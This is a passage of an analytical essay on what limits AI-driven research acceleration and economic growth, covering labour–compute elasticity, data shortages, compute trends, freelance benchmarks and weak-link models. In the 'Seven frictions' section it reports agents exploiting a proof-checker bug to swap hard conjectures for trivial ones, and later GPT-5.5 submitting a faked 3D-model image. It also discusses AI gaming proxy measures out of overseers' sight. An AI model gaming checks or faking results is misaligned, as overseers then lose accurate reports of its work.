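4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

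Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about twelve times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But step 3 assumes that $\rho$ is zero, which is the point in dispute. The CES formula gives quite different answers for other values, if research compute is held fixed:

| $\rho$ | Labour needed to double software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
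| −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.5 | 5.8 times | 42 times |
| −1 | Impossible | Impossible |

The second column shows that a doubling would count against a $\rho$ of −1 or below but can hardly distinguish 0 from −0.5. A tripling would be far more informative, if we knew how much research labour and research compute had changed.

### How much labour did AI add?

People's impressions of their own productivity are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, instead estimated the productivity gain from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with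 nothing else. A Cobb–Douglas function then gives a gain of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times.

The result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as planning experiments. If it replaces that work poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to the other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would need AI to have made coding 23 times faster. That frees so many hours that the total gain is still 2.75 times. With an elasticity of 2, the gain is 2.9 times. Kwa points out that the gains are this similar partly because the increase in code happens to be eightfold.

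The larger uncertainty is whether the code is as useful as before. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job and helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to about twofold. It would be higher if AI also helped with planning and analysis. Kwa's estimate covers only coding in the spring, while the twelvefold figure covers everything in the autumn, so they don't contradict each other. But they differ too much for anyone to read $\rho$ from the table yet.

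### Who bought the chips?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have been foolish not to. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}.$$

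If AI doubles research labour, the company has twice as many ideas to test, and its best response is to double research compute too. Software progress then doubles, with labour contributing 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44 percentage points to AI's help and 36 to the extra compute.

Tadepalli has no record of what Anthropic did, and infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. If chips get more expensive as a company takes more of them from other uses, it will add fewer, and AI's share of the credit is larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his argument, says that this share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who said staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no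 longer bottlenecked on code". The quote is consistent with a ceiling, but also with the Cobb–Douglas model, which has no ceiling and in which compute still becomes more valuable as labour grows.

How to divide the credit between the extra chips and AI is partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have had less use for the chips without AI's ideas. But the division matters for a software intelligence explosion, where hardware can't grow. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes twice the labour if compute also doubles, and 3.5 times the labour if it doesn't. A company that sped up while adding chips therefore hasn't shown that it could have sped up without them.

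The missing number may become public, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how AI companies divide their compute. A few years of these reports would give a far better estimate of the elasticity than assuming a ratio of one third.

### Research tasks that AI finishes alone

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November report with the same title, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

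Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing complex code to run finished models. Such code can be tested, so the lack of a verifier doesn't obviously explain the failures.

These figures measure how much of the thinking AI can do, and they can't show whether compute is scarce. They also cover only the tasks researchers chose to give AI. If researchers give harder tasks to better agents, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. If they delegate only tasks they expect AI to complete, 46% overstates how much of the whole job AI can do.

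Progress depends heavily on whether AI can learn to do the other 54% of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, technology lets the same compute do more of the tasks that AI can already do, and it shrinks the share that only people can do. If the human share stayed constant, it would limit progress however efficient AI became, much as the waiting does in Amdahl's law. OpenAI's figures are encouraging, because the share of tasks that agents failed fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. But the last tasks that AI learns to do may be the hardest, and judging which ideas deserve a large experiment could be one of them.

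OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its agents also take up chips that are then unavailable for experiments. According to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

### Three kinds of data shortage

Even with enough compute and ideas, a model needs something to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, distinguishes three things that can be in short supply:

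- **Quantity:** more data like the data a company already has, such as more encyclopedia articles, or more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's solution to a hard mathematics problem.
- **Coverage:** data on skills that are missing altogether. A model might have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but never the steps by which someone builds one.

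Davidson thinks any of these could delay the automation of AI research. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from training larger models. Companies have plenty of code, but few records of good judgement about which experiments to run. If skills learned on one task don't carry over to others, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

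He expects quantity to matter little once an explosion has begun. Better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. (The falling returns to repeated text apply within one training run, not across separate ones.)

Data quality is a harder problem. So far, companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods can raise data only to the level of the best human work, which Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, AI has to produce better examples itself. It can think about a problem for a long time and then train a new model to reach the same answer quickly, much as AlphaZero trained its network to prefer the moves its search had found.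 It can also set itself harder problems whose answers it can check.

When an AI invents a technique, training data has little coverage of it. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. None of these exist yet for a new technique. A person might learn it from one good paper, but current models are much less sample-efficient and need many varied examples. An AI that matches people at today's techniques could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. Davidson calls the extra resources needed to make up for this the *paradigm tax*. AI could write the missing tutorials, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

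### Would these shortages stop the acceleration?

Davidson argues that they would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same amount. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took. The logic is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose three successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months if data were no problem:

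| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| The handicap itself grows by half at each step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The second row supports him, since each step is still a third shorter than the one before. He has to rule out the case in the third row, where the handicap grows as fast as the researchers improve and so removes the acceleration.

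There is good reason to think it might grow. To learn from its own work, an AI needs some way to tell which work is good. It is easy to check whether a small model predicts text better than before, but much harder to judge whether an idea will still help at a thousand times the scale, or whether a line of research deserves a year of work. For these harder judgements, companies would have to train AI on substitutes, such as benchmark scores or another model's ratings. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and a more capable AI will find more ways to raise its score without doing better research. People would also find it harder to notice this as the work went beyond their understanding. Benchmark results could then keep accelerating after real progress had slowed.

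Davidson's partial answer is that an AI company does AI research itself, so it can see where its automated researchers go wrong and correct them. Their experiments provide the outside signal that Li and colleagues' self-judging model lacked. This is convincing for research that gives quick, measurable results. For judgements that take a long or very large experiment to test, the signal arrives too rarely to train on, and nobody has shown that skill on the quick tasks carries over to these judgements.

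Davidson's case on data also depends on his case on compute. Thinking longer about examples, writing tutorials for new techniques and running experiments to check them all use chips. With fixed hardware, a company can overcome a data shortage only by taking compute from something else. Many software advances may work only when companies also train at a larger scale, and Davidson accepts that this problem "could very plausibly block" an explosion. If so, he says, progress with fixed training compute might be half as fast. That would halve the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu, this number is $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, and it must exceed 1 for an explosion even if compute and labour are close substitutes. With the invented values used earlier, it would fall from 1.43 to 0.71, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson reasonably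 classes this as a limit on compute rather than on data.

The best evidence for his view is that progress has not slowed as training data approached the best quality humans can produce. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026, when companies were already paying leading experts for examples. However, the estimate relies on an index of mostly tasks with clear answers, for which AI can most easily make its own training data. The index would hardly reflect a growing weakness in research judgement.

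A more direct test would use techniques too new to appear in any training data. Researchers could give an AI system and a group of human experts the same short description of such a technique, then compare how well they use it on problems with known answers. If each generation of models did better against the experts, the paradigm tax would be shrinking, as Davidson expects. If the models improved only on familiar techniques, much of their performance would still depend on the human record.

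## What do these limits imply for the pace of AI progress?

Effective compute, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues get this figure by multiplying three trends from the past decade:

- The number of calculations a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, as it has for sixty years.
- Spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold a year.
- The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year. (One newer estimate is sixfold.)

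The product is 11.25, which they round down. Ten more years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Some consequences of AI progress would come from lower costs, without AI becoming more capable. By one calculation, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year even if spending stopped growing. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, worth about $6.5 million at public prices, would cost about $6 in ten years.

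### What ten times the compute buys

How much AI improves at a task depends on what limits its performance. The Chinchilla scaling law, with constants re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, roughly illustrates this. Suppose Chinchilla's developers get ten times as much compute every year. If they can find enough new text, they increase the model's size and its training data by the same factor. If they can't, they can only make the model larger.

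| Years of tenfold growth | Avoidable loss, with new text | Avoidable loss, without new text | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.817 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 1.817 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 1.817 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.083 | 1.817 |

More compute doesn't change the last column. With new text, the avoidable loss falls by a third each year. Without it, the yearly gain shrinks from 0.045 to 0.009, and the avoidable loss cannot fall below 0.075.

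The gains from more compute or better measurements vary by task. In the chess records, ten times the compute was associated with 242 more rating points, and in the persuasion experiments with 1.6 more points of opinion change. Measurements ten times as accurate could let weather forecasters predict up to five days further ahead, but more compute can't make up for missing measurements.

Better algorithms also help only with the tasks they were designed for. A faster way to train language models doesn't speed up the number field sieve, so someone factoring large numbers benefits only from cheaper chips and higher spending, which together increase the available computation 3.75-fold a year. Anyone who used the tenfold figure would expect to break a 2048-bit key in 10 or 11 years instead of about 18.

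### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with what might offset each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs short | Simulations, self-play, AI-made data, more efficient learning |
| Resource demand | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient systems |
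| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach never reaches human-level AI | New approaches, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
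| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

They don't predict which of these will matter most. On research getting harder, they cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many copies of them within hours or weeks. Little more than a year's growth in effective compute would be enough to run them. The extra copies would speed up only the thinking, though, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

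The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because that takes someone who experiences the world and turns it into symbols. In a thought experiment illustrating this limit, a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That is probably true, but no person of that time could have done it either. General relativity took centuries of observation as well as new concepts, so the example is better evidence of missing facts than of a special weakness in AI.

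The evaluation problem has already appeared in practice. In one case study, AI agents at a simulated conference were trying to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a proof checker without being asked, but this case suggests that agents will do so if the check is weak enough. Extra compute makes agents better at cheating when the checker is faulty.

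### If compute grows more slowly

METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best agents doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

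In their model, slower growth does damage twice. Companies train smaller models than they otherwise would, and they run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If $Y$ is the time horizon and $R$ is all the compute used for training and experiments, then in the long run

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\ln R}{dt},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and the doubling time goes from seven months to 14. Getting from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings. That is a little over four years at the old pace and more than eight and a half at the new one.

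Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On these projections, agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because agents reach that standard later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues' model contradicts Genewein and colleagues' calculation that AI would keep getting four times cheaper each year without growth in spending. The calculation treats algorithmic progress as a separate trend, but in the model it depends on compute for experiments. If spending stopped growing, raw compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is about 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. In the model, algorithmic progress would then slow from threefold a year to about 1.4-fold, and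 the time horizon would double only every 23 months.

The evidence for the model is limited. Within two families of language models, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute was roughly a straight line, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The model also assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, however many researchers they have. METR's later finding that AI assistance probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that research labour matters too. The delays are therefore most plausible if AI adds little to AI research.

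### Learning that has to happen on the road

AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Developers improved the cars through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data this produced improved the software. But a mistake in self-play is harmless, while a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand the tests only a little at each step.

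Suppose, for example, that a car has a dangerous fault that appears on average once in a million miles. Engineers would have to drive about three million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred test cars that each cover 100 miles a day would take 300 days. Ten thousand cars would take three days, but nobody should put that many cars with unknown faults on public roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever errors are costly and simulations are poor. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who already suspected sepsis.

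In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated whether AI could avoid this slow learning. Narayanan expected much of the learning to happen inside real organisations doing real work. Cotra thought skills might transfer from games, code and other simulated tasks. For example, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of examples an AI needs of a lawyer's long tasks from ten million to 10,000.

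Cotra also doubted that reliability has to come from endless practice. An agent that notices its own errors and learns from a few examples could correct itself, much as a new employee does. Narayanan replied that slow progress was likely but not logically necessary, and named results that would change his mind:

- Developers build a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, entirely or mostly in a laboratory.
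- Training on games carries over substantially to open-ended tasks.
- A small team makes an agent reliable enough for shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.

These are good tests because they separate ability from adoption. But an outsider can apply the first two only if AI companies disclose what their models trained on, which they rarely do.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

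Much of what an organisation knows is not in any document that a model could train on. In Noahpinion, Smith gives the example of Zeiss, whose mirror-making depends on small tricks spread among its employees. Another example is refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply, and Smith doubts that American or Japanese companies could match them overnight.

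He proposes recording the work. Refinery employees would wear smart glasses and gloves, and sensors would cover the plant. AI would combine the recordings and suggest small changes to the process, many of which would fail. The plant would keep the changes that worked and try again.

This would probably help, because no manager can watch every employee at once. But recordings only capture what people already do. To find out whether a new way of polishing a mirror is better, someone has to polish a mirror and measure it, which takes as long as before. AI could choose better trials and learn more from each one, so the gain would be largest in plants that can run many quick, cheap trials. To copy Zeiss's methods, the lagging companies would also need its recordings, which Zeiss has good reason not to share.

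### Would a better learner need less data?

Davidson, in Forethought, thinks AI would soon overcome these obstacles after a software intelligence explosion. He agrees that today's models would need millions of examples of each job, but he expects AI researchers to invent a way of learning that needs no more data than a person does. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in each occupation. He guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

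Davidson argues that a method developed on digital tasks could also work in the physical world, because learning methods transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method works for both. The transformer was first used to process language and now also handles images and sound. Humans can learn string theory even though human learning evolved for life on the savanna. This is a strong argument, and the human case alone proves that a learning method can transfer this widely.

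But by Xie and Alanwar's figures, a large language model still trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many words as a person takes in by age 20. If data needs fell threefold a year, as fast as compute needs have, closing that gap would take between six and ten and a half years. Davidson himself says it is unclear how much, if at all, the data efficiency of training has improved. His forecast therefore depends on an explosion that fits many years of research into one.

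The recordings also have gaps. Three hundred years of experience collected in parallel would include about 30 examples of an event that each worker meets once a decade, but no complete example of a decision whose results take five years to appear. Genewein and colleagues note that recordings of other people's decisions don't contain enough information about cause and effect to teach an AI to make those decisions itself. Apprentices fill that gap by trying the work and getting corrected, and an AI would have to do the same.

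Efficient learning reduces the data needed to acquire a skill much more than the data needed to prove that it is safe. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, so an AI that learned as efficiently might not need millions of miles of practice. But engineers would still have to test it for three million miles to have a good chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a million miles.

Davidson acknowledges that companies may refuse to give away the data that sets them apart. He suggests that AI companies could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private model for each firm. A private model protects the firm's advantage, but it learns more slowly because it can't use other firms' experience. When only one company has a skill, there aren't a thousand workers to record, and Davidson accepts that AI would have to shadow the people who have it.

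He makes a good case that existing jobs need not take decades to learn. His argument doesn't apply to work that requires facts nobody has, such as which protein to target in a poorly understood disease, because there is no expert whose work could be recorded.

### Freelance projects and software releases

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

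新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, reports that the agents had a new set-up in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for changes. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. Some of the rise to 16.1% therefore came from the new set-up and the larger budget.

Even so, the rise matters because the results of these projects are hard to check. When the Center for AI Safety, which helps run the test, tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. Williams doubted that AI's gains in mathematics and coding would spread far beyond those fields. Progress on animation and architecture is evidence against that view, although the companies may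 have trained their models on similar projects.

The July results also limit how far anyone can generalise METR's trend. Longer software tasks are usually harder for AI, but on the freelance projects the time a person needed did not predict whether AI would succeed. Every project also comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the index is weak evidence about jobs in which much of the work is finding out what the client wants or how the company does things.

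Evidence from working programmers is less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their output changed as follows:

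| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. In the CES formula with equal weights, this elasticity would cap the gain at 26%, however much code AI wrote.

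More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but in four large marketplaces the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

The two sets of results are compatible. The freelance index measures what an agent can do alone when given a complete assignment, while the GitHub study measures what happens when AI speeds up some stages of a longer process. The study also ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out. The cap comes from the remaining human stages, so it could rise quickly if agents learn to review code and manage releases as well as they write code.

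### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. In a *weak-link* model, every task is essential and more of one can't easily make up for less of another, so the scarcest task limits total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses such a model, built with the CES function and an elasticity of substitution below 1.

With an elasticity of exactly 0.5 and the inputs to all other tasks held fixed, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If machines did an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share $p$ of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

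$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

If machines could do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, total output would only double. Automating 90% of tasks this way would raise it tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. Most of the growth therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

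Jones and Tonetti argue that automation has raised American productivity by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Their projections vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic".

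In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that the fastest growth the economists consider for 2040, 13% a year, is too low, and expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. The GitHub study supports the economists on bottlenecks, at least for now. The freelance index supports the optimists on speed, because it rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which has little precedent in the history of automation. But the index measures what AI can do, and companies may take years to use it. So the weak-link model's account of bottlenecks deserves more trust than its timeline.

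Weak links don't protect against harm in the same way. As Jones points out, an attacker needs to break only one link, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage to the financial system long before AI raises growth much.

### Which trends can forecasters extend?

Forecasters can fairly safely extend trends in the inputs to AI for a few years if they treat each input separately. Chips have improved steadily for sixty years, but spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because a company that spends $50 billion now would be spending nearly $5 trillion in five years. Forecasting compute beyond the next few years therefore requires forecasting AI revenue.

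Performance trends are safest to extrapolate where the task supplies all the necessary information and results are easy to check. Even then, the trend depends on how performance is measured. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about four times since October 2025, but it can't double twice more without passing 100%. The curve should therefore flatten even if AI keeps improving just as fast.

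Where facts are missing, compute trends can't provide a date. A better starting point is

$$T \approx n \times t,$$

where $n$ is the number of experiments that have to follow one another and $t$ is the time each one takes. A factory that needs five successive trials of three months each will take at least 15 months. Better AI may reduce $n$ by choosing better trials, and better instruments may reduce $t$, but forecasters need evidence about that particular field to say by how much.

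| Forecast | Can the past trend be extended? | What needs a separate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of today's AI abilities | Yes, for several years | Whether algorithms keep improving if spending slows |
| Mathematics and other checkable problems | Yes, cautiously | Computational hardness, which can make the next problem far more expensive |
| Length of software tasks AI can finish | Only alongside a forecast of compute | How much AI speeds up its own research |
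| Freelance work with a complete brief | Yes, but as a curve that flattens near 100% | Which projects depend on facts outside the brief |
| Jobs that depend on unwritten know-how | No | How much experience AI needs, and who will share it |
| Treatments for slow diseases | No | The number and length of trials |
| Elections and daily weather | Only down to the irreducible error | Where that floor lies, and whether new measurements could lower it |
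| Economic growth | No | Which tasks people still do, and how fast that share is falling |
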